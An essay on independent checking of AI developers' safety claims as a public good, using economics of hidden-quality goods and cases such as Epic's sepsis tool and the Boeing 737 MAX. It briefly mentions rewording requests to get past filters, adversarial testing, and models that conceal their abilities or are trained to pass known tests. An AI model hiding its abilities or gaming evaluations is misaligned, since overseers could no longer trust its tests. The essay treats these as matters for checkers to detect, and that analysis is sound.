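# Independent checking of AI safety claims as a public good distinct from safety research

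## What is a safety claim, and why can outsiders not judge it themselves?

Developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly make statements about how dangerous their systems are and what they have done about it. Many of these statements appear in system cards, the reports published alongside new models. A safety claim is any such statement that could turn out true or false, whether it concerns a system's dangers, its safeguards or the company's conduct. Independent checking means finding out whether a safety claim is true, and it is done by people who answer to someone other than the developer. They include nonprofit evaluators, audit firms, government institutes and academic teams.

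The subject draws on both recent AI policy writing and a branch of economics that studies goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge. That branch began around 1970 with work on used cars and car repair.

A capability claim is a statement that a system falls below a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are developers, gives an example: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". Governments and regulators have the most use for such claims because they are responsible for public security. Developers act on them too. Under the safety frameworks the Forum describes, developers must add protective measures only when a model crosses a threshold. If the claim is wrong, they don't build the protections the model should have had.

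A safeguard claim is a claim that a protective measure works, for instance that a filter blocks requests for help with a cyberattack or that training has cut harmful answers to an acceptable level. Business customers rely on these claims because they build products on the developer's model and are exposed to whatever its safeguards miss. Insurers also rely on them when deciding whether to cover those customers.

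A conduct claim is a claim that a company did what its own policy requires, such as running specified tests before release. Legislators, investors and the public rely on conduct claims wherever a company's voluntary commitment takes the place of a legal duty.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Records and staff interviews can often settle a conduct claim. A capability claim is harder to check because it rests on a system's failure at some task, which may only mean that the test was weak. The Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety reasoning. One successful attack can refute a safeguard claim, but failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are.

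Some true claims are hardly worth checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system of outside audits, gives the example of a company that announces only that it thought about safety before deploying its system. A checker could confirm that without anyone learning anything useful. For this reason, the paper recommends that auditors hold companies to outside standards as well as to the companies' own claims.

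### Verification, evaluation and audit

Writers on AI policy use the words "verification", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, and Brundage and colleagues give the most careful definitions available. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. One of their examples is a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation is broader and means measuring, characterising or analysing the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. A test that scores a model on a set of chemistry questions is an evaluation, and it counts as verification only when it is used to check a claim about what the score is or what it shows. Assessment covers both verification and evaluation.

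An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. For the most capable AI systems, one proposal also requires that the auditor have deep and secure access to non-public information, and includes a scale of AI Assurance Levels that grades how much confidence an audit deserves. According to that proposal, auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although a growing field of less thorough assessment did.

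Safety research, such as inventing a better filter or working out why models deceive their users, changes what developers can build, whereas checking changes what other people know about a system that already exists. The two activities share methods and often staff, and checking can also lead to safer systems. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release. But when a checker confirms that a safeguard is sound, a regulator, an insurer and a customer may all gain grounds for a belief that they previously had to take on trust, although the system is no safer than before and the exercise has produced very little as research.

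Outside assessments also differ in what they are for, and the Frontier Model Forum sorts them by function. Confirmation means examining how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow from them. This is a confirmatory check, and it can take several forms:

- In replication, the assessor runs the developer's tests again. This can expose a coding mistake in the original, or a model whose score swings when someone changes the wording of a question slightly. An exact repeat is often difficult, because it needs a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the prompts to the scoring rules.
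- In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Questions about pathogens may capture the ability to make a weapon, or they may capture ordinary knowledge of microbiology. A review on paper cannot catch errors that only appear when someone runs the test.
- In a holistic review, the assessor follows the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. The documents describe safeguards as their designers intended them, and the safeguards in operation may differ.

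The Frontier Model Forum's second function is robustness, an independent-method check in which the assessor tests the same claim by methods it chooses. These include open-ended testing and adversarial testing, where the assessor tries to break through the safeguards with techniques a malicious user might employ. The choice between confirmation and robustness matters most when the developer's test is badly designed, because replicating it faithfully will reproduce the bad answer, and a methodology review will help only if the reviewer spots the flaw. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, while models near or past one might benefit from both.

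The remaining function in the Forum's scheme, supplementation, means giving the developer extra expertise or staff. The Forum acknowledges that this is less about evaluating claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity in busy periods. A contractor who writes a biology test for a developer and reports only to that developer is doing in-house testing, even as a separate organisation. The scheme is also limited by its authorship, because it describes what member companies do or have considered doing with models and safeguards. It expressly leaves out broader auditing, so it does not cover most conduct claims.

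### Goods whose quality the buyer cannot see

Customers and regulators cannot judge a safety claim for themselves, partly because they lack access to the evidence. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, shows whether the result applies in other settings, or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon would be useful to that person, and a full description of a safeguard would help people evade it. Developers may also use some dangerous systems only inside the company, where customers cannot try them. Even if companies published everything, most readers could not interpret it.

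Economists have a classification that fits this situation fairly well. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by consuming them. The distinction affects how much buyers can rely on a seller's statements. Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, argued that advertising gives buyers direct information about search qualities, since they can check those claims by inspecting the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example, because a driver cannot tell from a working car whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*,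 observe that customers still worry after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

The term has since acquired two meanings, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In the first, customers do not know what they need but do notice how well what they get works for them, as with repairs and medical treatment. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot tell whether they have received it, as with tuna caught without harming dolphins, which tastes the same as any other tuna.

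Conduct claims are credence goods in the same way as tuna, because customers cannot tell from a model whether the company ran the tests it promised. Safeguard claims are closer to car repair. The developer both diagnoses how much protection a model needs and provides it, so it can provide too little.

Even ordinary AI services are partly like this. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, notes that users can usually see a service's price and speed, but its reliability and the cost of its errors often stay partly hidden after use. The preprint models two competing firms that can each offer high or low quality. A firm with the better product can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. Under certain conditions, both firms in the model settle on low quality, even though society would be better off with one high-quality provider. This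 result is theoretical and does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

Claims about catastrophic risk are an extreme case, first because the failure may be rare. Suppose, using invented rates, that a carelessly protected model leads to a disaster in one year out of a hundred, and a carefully protected one in one year out of a thousand. An observer starts out thinking that the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. After a year without a disaster, the observer should put the probability that the developer was careful at 50.2%. After ten such years it would be about 52%, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from experience about whether the developer was careful.

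The harm could also surface years after someone steals a model or uses it to plan an attack, and investigators might never connect it to the safeguard that failed.

The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic may never have bought anything from the AI developer. Someone who drinks a bad wine knows to change brands, but the developer's customers may be entirely satisfied while strangers are harmed.

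### What happens to careful sellers

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how hidden quality affects a market, using the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, and owners of good cars choose not to sell. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared, called the article probably the single most important contribution to the literature on the economics of information.

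The same argument applies to AI systems. Suppose customers value access to a carefully tested system at 100 and access to a carelessly tested one at 40, and that supplying a customer costs a careful developer 80 and a careless developer 30. If customers could tell the systems apart, both kinds would sell. Each sale of a carefully tested system would produce a gain of 20 for buyer and seller to share, compared with 10 for a carelessly tested one.

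Now suppose customers cannot tell which developers are careful and know only that half of them are. A customer expects a value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 and will offer no more than that. At 70 a careful developer loses 10 on every sale, so careful developers leave. Customers can work this out, so they expect a careless system and cut their offer to 40, and only careless developers keep selling. A careful developer would gain nothing by truthfully announcing that its system is careful, because a careless developer can publish the same sentence at no cost.

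The result depends on *q*, the share of developers that are careful. Customers offer 40 + 60*q*, which reaches 80 when *q* is two thirds. Above that point careful developers can stay in the market, but their margin is small. When three quarters of developers are careful, the price is 85, so a careful developer earns 5 on each sale and a careless one earns 55. Any developer that can cut its testing unseen therefore gains 50 per sale by doing so, and each one that does lowers the share towards two thirds.

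In Akerlof's own version, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. At a price *p*, owners offer only cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average car on offer is worth at most *p*/2 to its owner and at most three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse to buy, and no car sells at any price, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

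The market for the most capable AI models differs from a used-car lot in several ways, some of which weaken the argument. It has few sellers, so a large business customer can form a separate opinion of each developer instead of offering them all one average price. Customers also deal with the same developers year after year, and developers have reputations to protect. Akerlof himself listed brand names among the institutions that counteract the problem, because they let customers retaliate when quality disappoints. A developer that cannot earn a premium for care is also unlikely to leave the market, since it can stay and take less care. The numbers are therefore better read as a prediction about hidden effort than about who goes out of business.

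Reputation, however, can only discipline sellers if customers find out how well they were served. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market for credence goods with 936 participants, in which sellers could provide too little, provide too much or overcharge. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect on the market's efficiency, but making sellers liable for providing sufficient quality had a crucial effect. They contrast this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which modelled experience goods and found that reputation did help. Buyers in the credence goods market could not learn how a seller had treated other people, so reputation was weaker there in that respect than it is for AI developers, whose records are partly public. But those buyers could at least see afterwards whether what they got had met their need, which a customer who relies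 on a claim about catastrophic risk usually cannot.

A company's reputation also depends partly on how its competitors behave. Brundage and colleagues cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal as an example of a safety failure that spreads distrust across companies, sometimes for years. A developer's competitors therefore share the benefit when it takes more care and the damage when it takes less. Brundage and colleagues also expect adverse selection in AI, because less cautious companies can make similar claims at lower expense.

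The earlier example also assumed, as the lemons model does, that customers care a great deal whether a system is careful, but much of the harm from catastrophic risk falls on other people. Suppose that customers therefore value the careless system at 60 instead of 40. Selling the careless system now yields a gain of 30 and selling the careful one still yields 20, so even a perfectly informed customer would choose the careless system. Better information repairs a lemons market only if the people who receive it bear the harm or can act for those who do. This is one reason why regulators, insurers and the public matter as readers of a check, alongside paying customers.

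Akerlof's other remedies were guarantees and licensing. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, which works for a washing machine but fails when the possible damage exceeds anything the seller could pay. Licensing relies on a third party who can tell good from bad. So does certification, in which a certifier examines a seller and tells buyers whether it meets a standard. GCRI's *AI Certification*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a 2021 paper by Cihon and colleagues, describes narrowing this gap between insiders and outsiders as a primary role of certification, and adds that certification's value depends on certifying the right thing. In the first set of numbers, a careful developer driven out by the offer of 70 could pay up to 20 per sale for a check that customers believed, and be no worse off than if it had left. Other people could use the published result too, including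 some who will never buy the product. A public good is one that a person can use without using it up, and from which others cannot easily be shut out. Street lighting is the usual example. A published verdict on a safety claim resembles it in at least the first respect, since an insurer can still use a verdict that a regulator has already read.

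## Why does a developer's own testing not earn the same trust?

Developers already publish assessments of their own systems, which anyone can read for free. Kahn (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the leading companies publish results from many of their safety tests, but that consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what the companies tell them about those tests. Outsiders might withhold that trust because they think the developer tested honestly but missed something, or because they think it wanted a particular answer.

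An honest blind spot is a fault that the developer's tests would miss even if nobody at the company cared about the result. For example, people who design a filter tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. Finding such a fault requires a different method or different people. Those people need not be independent, since a second team inside the company or a paid contractor may well find it.

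A developer's stake in the result can distort what it reports even when its tests are good. A developer that finds a model dangerous may have to delay a release, build expensive protections or disappoint a customer. Its staff can rerun a test until the result improves, reword the claim so that it is still barely true, or leave out the bad result. Many of them will think they are being reasonable. Better methods do little to prevent this. A checker who loses nothing by reporting bad news does help, even if they use the developer's own tests.

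### What a report of "safe" is worth

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an outsider expects 70% of a certain kind of safety claim to be true, or 700 out of 1,000. The developer has an interest in the answer, and it reports "safe" for 98% of the 700 true claims and 80% of the 300 false ones. That makes 686 correct reports and 240 incorrect ones, so a claim the developer reports as safe is true in 686 cases out of 926, or about 74%. The developer's report has raised the outsider's confidence by only about four percentage points.

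Now suppose that an independent checker confirms 95% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It confirms 665 true claims and 60 false ones, so about 92% of the claims it confirms are true. How much a report changes the outsider's confidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. The developer is only about 1.2 times as likely to report "safe" when the claim is true as when it is false, while the checker is 4.75 times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one. The checker also wrongly rejects 35 true claims, compared with 14 for the developer, and these errors hurt careful developers.

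Outsiders should, however, usually believe a developer that reports a problem against its own interest. In this example, the developer reports a problem in only 74 cases out of 1,000, and the claim is false in 60 of those 74.

Better in-house testing does little to increase outsiders' trust if the developer hides most bad results. Suppose its tests find a fault in 80% of false claims and raise a false alarm on 8% of true ones, and that it discloses one bad result in four and otherwise reports "safe". It would then report "safe" for 98% of true claims and 80% of false ones, the figures used above. With the same reporting, perfect tests would raise outsiders' confidence in a claim reported "safe" only from 74% to 76%. Keeping the old tests but reporting every result would raise it to 91%.

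| Who reports | "Safe" when the claim is true | "Safe" when the claim is false | Outsider's belief after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that passes on one bad result in four | 98% | 80% | 74% |
| The same developer with perfect tests | 100% | 75% | 76% |
| The same developer with its old tests, reporting every result | 92% | 20% | 91% |
| Independent checker | 95% | 20% | 92% |

A completely honest developer would produce the same first row if its tests caught only 20% of false claims and raised false alarms on 2% of true ones. If outsiders knew that the developer was honest, they would have good reason to trust its reports more when its tests improved. Usually they do not know, because they see the reports and not the results behind them. The figure of one bad result in four is therefore their guess about the company, and a company that publishes everything still earns only 74% confidence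 until it can show them that it does.

The example assumes that a claim is simply true or false, that outsiders know everyone's error rates roughly, and that they start out 70% confident that the claim is true. An outsider who starts at 20% reaches 23% after the developer's report and 54% after the checker's. The example also assumes that the checker is competent and has enough access. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that restricted access makes outside evaluators miss more dangers. If a checker's access were so limited that 80% of false claims got through, its report would raise confidence from 70% to only 73%, slightly less than the developer's own report would.

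### Why silence does not give bad news away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should not need a checker at all, a result economists call unravelling. Suppose that five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and that each can publish its true score at no cost. If none of them publishes, customers assume the average of 60 for all five, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. The three silent ones now average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes, and customers can work out that the last one has 20. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that, in general, the audience takes silence as a sign that a firm lacks the best news, and eventually all the firms disclose.

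If this worked for AI, developers would publish their safety results without being asked, and hidden quality would not drive careful sellers out of the market the way it does in the lemons argument. But it depends on several conditions, most of which are doubtful here.

The result requires that sellers be unable to lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later paper in the same field, describes it as holding when antifraud law is strong enough to limit sellers to truthful disclosures that cost nothing. Antifraud law applies to AI companies, but a court can punish a false statement only after someone shows it was false, and outsiders can seldom do that with a claim about a model's dangers.

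Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that some sellers stay silent when disclosure is not free. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, so customers cannot assume that a developer's silence means its test results were bad.

Customers can take a seller's silence as bad news only if they know the seller has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers are uninformed, sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed. Outsiders often do not know which tests a developer ran, so they cannot tell whether a silent developer is withholding a bad result or has no result to disclose. This may even give a developer a reason not to run a test.

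Finally, the audience must want the same thing and be suitably suspicious of silence. *Silence is Safest* deals with firms that are unsure what their audience prefers, as AI developers often are. A high score for finding security holes in software is good news to a company that sells security services and bad news to a regulator. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested suspicion in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple laboratory game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and held back bad news, and many of the others were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Customers get very little such feedback about rare disasters.

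A developer may also have easier ways to win trust. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which applies the theory to AI services, argues that companies can increase usage through cues of trustworthiness, such as a fluent and confident style, instead of information that users could verify. Older industries have not behaved as the unravelling theory predicts either. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association, the American trade body, opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades, although the theory implies that every restaurant except the worst should have wanted to display its grade.

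The argument still has some force when a developer has only weak excuses for not publishing its results. If four developers publish their results on a standard test, the results are safe to publish, and everyone knows a fifth developer ran the test but didn't publish, customers can reasonably think worse of the fifth.

### Drug trials, a hospital alarm and an aircraft

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on what happens when a seller tests its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence network Cochrane, pooled 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on effectiveness (25 papers, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, about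 64 out of 100 industry studies would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The evidence on harms was inconclusive, because only four papers covered them and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

The reviewers concluded that standard tools for assessing bias could not explain the gap. Industry studies did as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received what). The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, told Medical Xpress, in *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), that the evidence was "definitive". The reviewers listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the choice of question, the analysis, selective reporting and a generous write-up. The write-up does seem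 to matter, since conclusions agreed with results less often in industry studies.

The review's own grades were moderate for the results on whether products worked and low for the conclusions, so "definitive" is too strong. Sponsors were also not assigned at random, and companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect the drug to work. In that case, part of the gap reflects good judgement about drugs. The finding about quality checks is probably the most useful one for AI, because a reviewer who finds the methods in a developer's test report sound has ruled out less bias than one might think.

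The Epic sepsis model is a clear example of a blind spot. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool that warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure of accuracy is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

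Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis prediction tool on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis (67%), while raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

Epic and the University of Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The tool could therefore get credit for flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use, and left out alerts that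 came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, added that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. Finding the problem took an independent-method check, since repeating Epic's test would presumably have produced the same result.

Epic disputed the study, telling the Pew Charitable Trusts for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* that the researchers had not calibrated the tool to their own patients, had used a different definition and had ignored two published studies of its performance. Results from other outside tests of the tool ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so one outside check in one hospital system was not conclusive.

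Epic later replaced the tool and adopted the current international definition of sepsis. The Michigan study may not have prompted the new version, since an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work on it began in February 2021, four months before the study appeared. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it to local records. This time the outside results mostly confirmed the company's claim, with figures between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests.

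They also learned things that the headline figure did not show. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, and the score needed to reach that setting ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. Even after the truth about the original tool was published, more than 100 health care organisations were still running it in August 2025, by Epic's own count.

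The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a company's stake in the result can compromise safety checks even when a regulator is formally in charge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, delegates much of the detailed approval work to engineers who act on the agency's behalf but are employed by the manufacturer. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

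In its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated wrongly. Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots responding within a few seconds, and the committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about the test pilot's slower response. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding engineers with delegated authority perceived potential undue pressure. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth about $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

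This is one case, and people study it because it went so badly. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and flying in American airliners became extremely safe over the same period. The failure was also partly a blind spot, since the engineers' assumption about pilots was a poor one whatever their motives. But for years the company had the information that would have corrected the assumption, which suggests that the FAA's problem was not a lack of in-house testing.

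### When a developer's own word is enough

There is a serious case for relying on developers. They know their systems best, because they have the training records, the earlier versions and the people who built them. They also have far more staff and computing power than any nonprofit or university team. Outsiders make mistakes because they lack this knowledge, and Epic's complaint that the Michigan team had not calibrated the tool was a reasonable kind of objection, whether or not it was correct. A developer's own team will be the first to find many faults, and is often the only one able to find them.

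Whether a developer will report the truth about its systems depends on what it stands to lose. A company that makes a false claim risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits and the loss of large customers. Kahn adds that AI companies that sell shares to the public could face shareholder suits or action by the securities regulator if they fail to employ auditors and something later goes wrong. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, liability was what made sellers provide sufficient quality.

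Penalties deter false safety claims only if someone can find out that the claims are false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that falsely reporting a model as safe saves a developer $50 million by avoiding a delay, and that exposure would cost it $500 million. Lying pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. Exposure is nearly certain for a claim about a model's speed, or its error rate on a task that customers run every day, so the company's word is good enough. For a claim that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, the chance of exposure is tiny in any given year, and exposure might come through a disaster that costs more than the company could pay. The threat of a large loss did not ensure that Boeing kept the FAA informed.

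Developers' reports deserve the most trust when customers can soon test them, when they go against the company's interest, or when the company has bound itself in advance. A developer can bind itself by publishing a test plan and a pass mark before testing and promising to release whatever result follows, so long as outsiders would notice a broken promise. Employees can also help, because they often know when a report is misleading. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests paying people who reveal false claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for people who report financial fraud. One of his examples is a developer that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors. The scheme is only a proposal, and he warns that it could encourage people to leak sensitive technology or invent wrongdoing.

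Occasional outside checks can have a similar effect, and they make the developer's own tests more convincing. Suppose a checker examines one claim in five, chosen at random, and catches 80% of the false ones. A false report then has a 16% chance of exposure, above the 10% at which lying stops benefiting the developer. Suppose outsiders come to believe that the checks lead the developer to report nine bad results in ten instead of one in four. A report of "safe", from the same tests as before, would then raise their confidence in a claim from 70% to about 89%, even if no outsider had examined that claim.

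## Is checking a public good, and will the market pay for enough of it?

Outside checks can make a developer's reports more believable even on points no outsider has examined, so part of a check's value goes to people who didn't order or pay for it. That is the usual reason for calling independent checking a public good. The term fits some of what checkers produce, but it is a poor fit for what companies most like to buy.

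Reading a finding doesn't use it up, but who can read it depends on how the checker releases it. Everyone can use a finding published on a public website. A finding delivered under a confidentiality agreement is a private service, like a lawyer's advice. A certificate falls in between, because anyone can read it once it is issued, but the checker can withhold it until the developer pays.

Adverse findings are the clearest public good. If a checker discovers that rewording a request gets it past a developer's filter, publishing this helps the developer's customers, competitors with similar filters and any government worried about misuse. It may also help attackers, so a sensible checker first gives the developer time to fix the fault. Comparisons across companies are also public goods. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, complain that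 nobody outside the companies can tell which have excellent safety practices and which have mediocre ones. A ranking would show this, but no developer can produce a credible one, and at most one developer would come first, which gives the others less reason to pay for it.

Testing methods are public goods, but they can become less useful once developers know them. A good method for detecting whether a model conceals its abilities would serve every checker for years. But a developer that knows a test in advance can train its model to pass, and Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against such gaming. Some of the most useful tests may therefore have to stay secret.

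The private outputs are the ones with an obvious buyer. A pass mark can win a developer contracts, and a confidential report on its weaknesses helps it fix them before anyone else notices. Even the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would be largely private, with the full report going to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and the public getting a summary or a redacted version. There are good reasons for this confidentiality, but it means most of the information an audit produces would not be a public good.

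### How checking differs from safety research

Safety research is partly a public good too. If one developer publishes a training method that makes models refuse dangerous requests more reliably, its competitors can test the method on their own models. They don't need to trust the inventor, because the method's effect doesn't depend on who invented it.

The value of a check depends on who does it. In the invented example used earlier, a report of "safe" left an outsider 74% confident if it came from the developer and 92% confident if it came from an independent checker. So a company's own staff can't provide an outsider's opinion, even though the company can pay them to do research that is useful to everyone.

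The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the statement that a fix works is itself a safety claim. Customers and legislators can't test that claim themselves, as a competing developer can, so they still need someone to check it.

Checks also go out of date faster than most research. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They propose that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. An explanation of why a type of filter fails may stay useful through several generations of models, but a verdict on one company's filter has to be renewed, and somebody has to pay each time.

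Checking and safety research overlap in the development of new auditing methods. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the upper two. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company being audited. This would take new tools, such as software that analyses sensitive records and shows the auditor only the conclusion. Building such a tool is research, and a developer could reasonably pay for it if outsiders could inspect it. Using the tool to reach a verdict on that developer is checking, so it again matters who does the work.

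### Why companies pay for good news

A developer deciding whether to buy a check will mostly weigh what a good result would earn against what a bad one would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer thinks it has a 70% chance of passing. A pass would bring in $3 million of business, a published failure would lose it $10 million, and the check costs $500,000. If the checker insists on publishing the result either way, the developer expects to lose $1.4 million and declines. If the developer can keep a failure private, it expects to gain $1.6 million and buys the check.

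The developer in this example would agree to publication only if it rated its chance of passing above about 81%. Published checks would therefore come mostly from companies that were already confident, or from contracts that let the company withhold a failing result. After a private failure, the developer can still repair the fault, but the public learns nothing. Brundage and colleagues report that developers today can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

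Customers would gain from unfavourable findings, but each has a reason to let someone else pay. Suppose a check costs $2 million, and each of a developer's 400 business customers would gain $15,000 from knowing the result. Together they would gain $6 million, so the check is worth doing. But no single customer will pay $2 million for a $15,000 benefit, and anyone who expects the others to share the cost does best by contributing nothing and reading the report. A very large customer might commission a check alone, but it would have little reason to publish the result, because its competitors could then use it for free.

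Even a perfectly organised group of customers would buy too little checking, because it would ignore harm to other people. Suppose a more thorough check costs $20 million, is worth $6 million to the customers, and reduces the expected damage to other people by $30 million. The customers would refuse to pay for it, even though its total benefit is $36 million.

Some people profit from bad news about a company. Investors who bet against its shares sometimes pay for investigations, and so do lawyers preparing a lawsuit. These investigators are useful, but they are biased toward cases with a traded share price to move or a victim to represent, and there may be neither before a catastrophe.

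### What the milk scandal cost innocent companies

Developers also have a stake in one another's conduct, and the 2008 Chinese milk scandal shows how large it can be. Suppliers to several dairy companies had watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The standard protein test measured nitrogen, so the diluted milk passed. By the Chinese government's count, about 300,000 babies fell ill and six died. Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, had been officially exempt from quality inspections. When inspectors tested infant formula across the industry, they found melamine in products from 22 companies.

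Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, measured how the 2008 contamination scandal affected Chinese dairy exports. Export revenue at the contaminated companies fell by 84% relative to the industry trend. The effect on uncontaminated companies was about 64% as large. Companies cleared by government inspectors did no better than companies that were never inspected.

The result on cleared companies is a problem for anyone who recommends checking. Plausibly, foreign buyers no longer believed the Chinese authorities, so a clean result did nothing to reassure them. If so, a checker needs to build its reputation before a scandal, because it can't do so quickly during one. But foreign buyers may instead never have seen the inspection results, or may have found it simpler to buy from another country.

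AI customers can probably tell the leading developers apart more easily than foreign importers could tell Chinese dairies apart. That should limit how far distrust spreads among customers, though it would do less to stop a government from restricting the whole industry after one company's disaster. In either case, a careful developer benefits from checks on its competitors but would prefer that others pay for them. An industry body could collect the money from all developers, but the industry would then be in charge of its own checks.

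### What economists predict about certifiers

*Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser, 1993) explains how a market can support someone whose business is judging quality. In its model, a middleman buys goods of hidden quality and resells them. Suppose learning to spot a bad item costs $1,000 and saves $10 on each purchase. Someone who buys one item won't bother to learn, but a middleman who handles 500 items saves $5,000. The middleman also stays in the market after each sale, so it would risk its reputation by passing off bad goods as good ones.

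A checker of AI safety claims shares the first advantage, because it can use the same skills and equipment on many models. But Biglaiser's middleman owns the goods for a time and loses money if it misjudges them, while an audit firm buys nothing. An insurer that covers a developer's customers is closer to the middleman, since it pays when its judgement is wrong.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that never lies but chooses how much to reveal. A single certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose. Sellers, who know their own quality, decide whether to pay, and buyers then bid based on what they have learned. In the model, the certifier may earn the most by revealing almost nothing.

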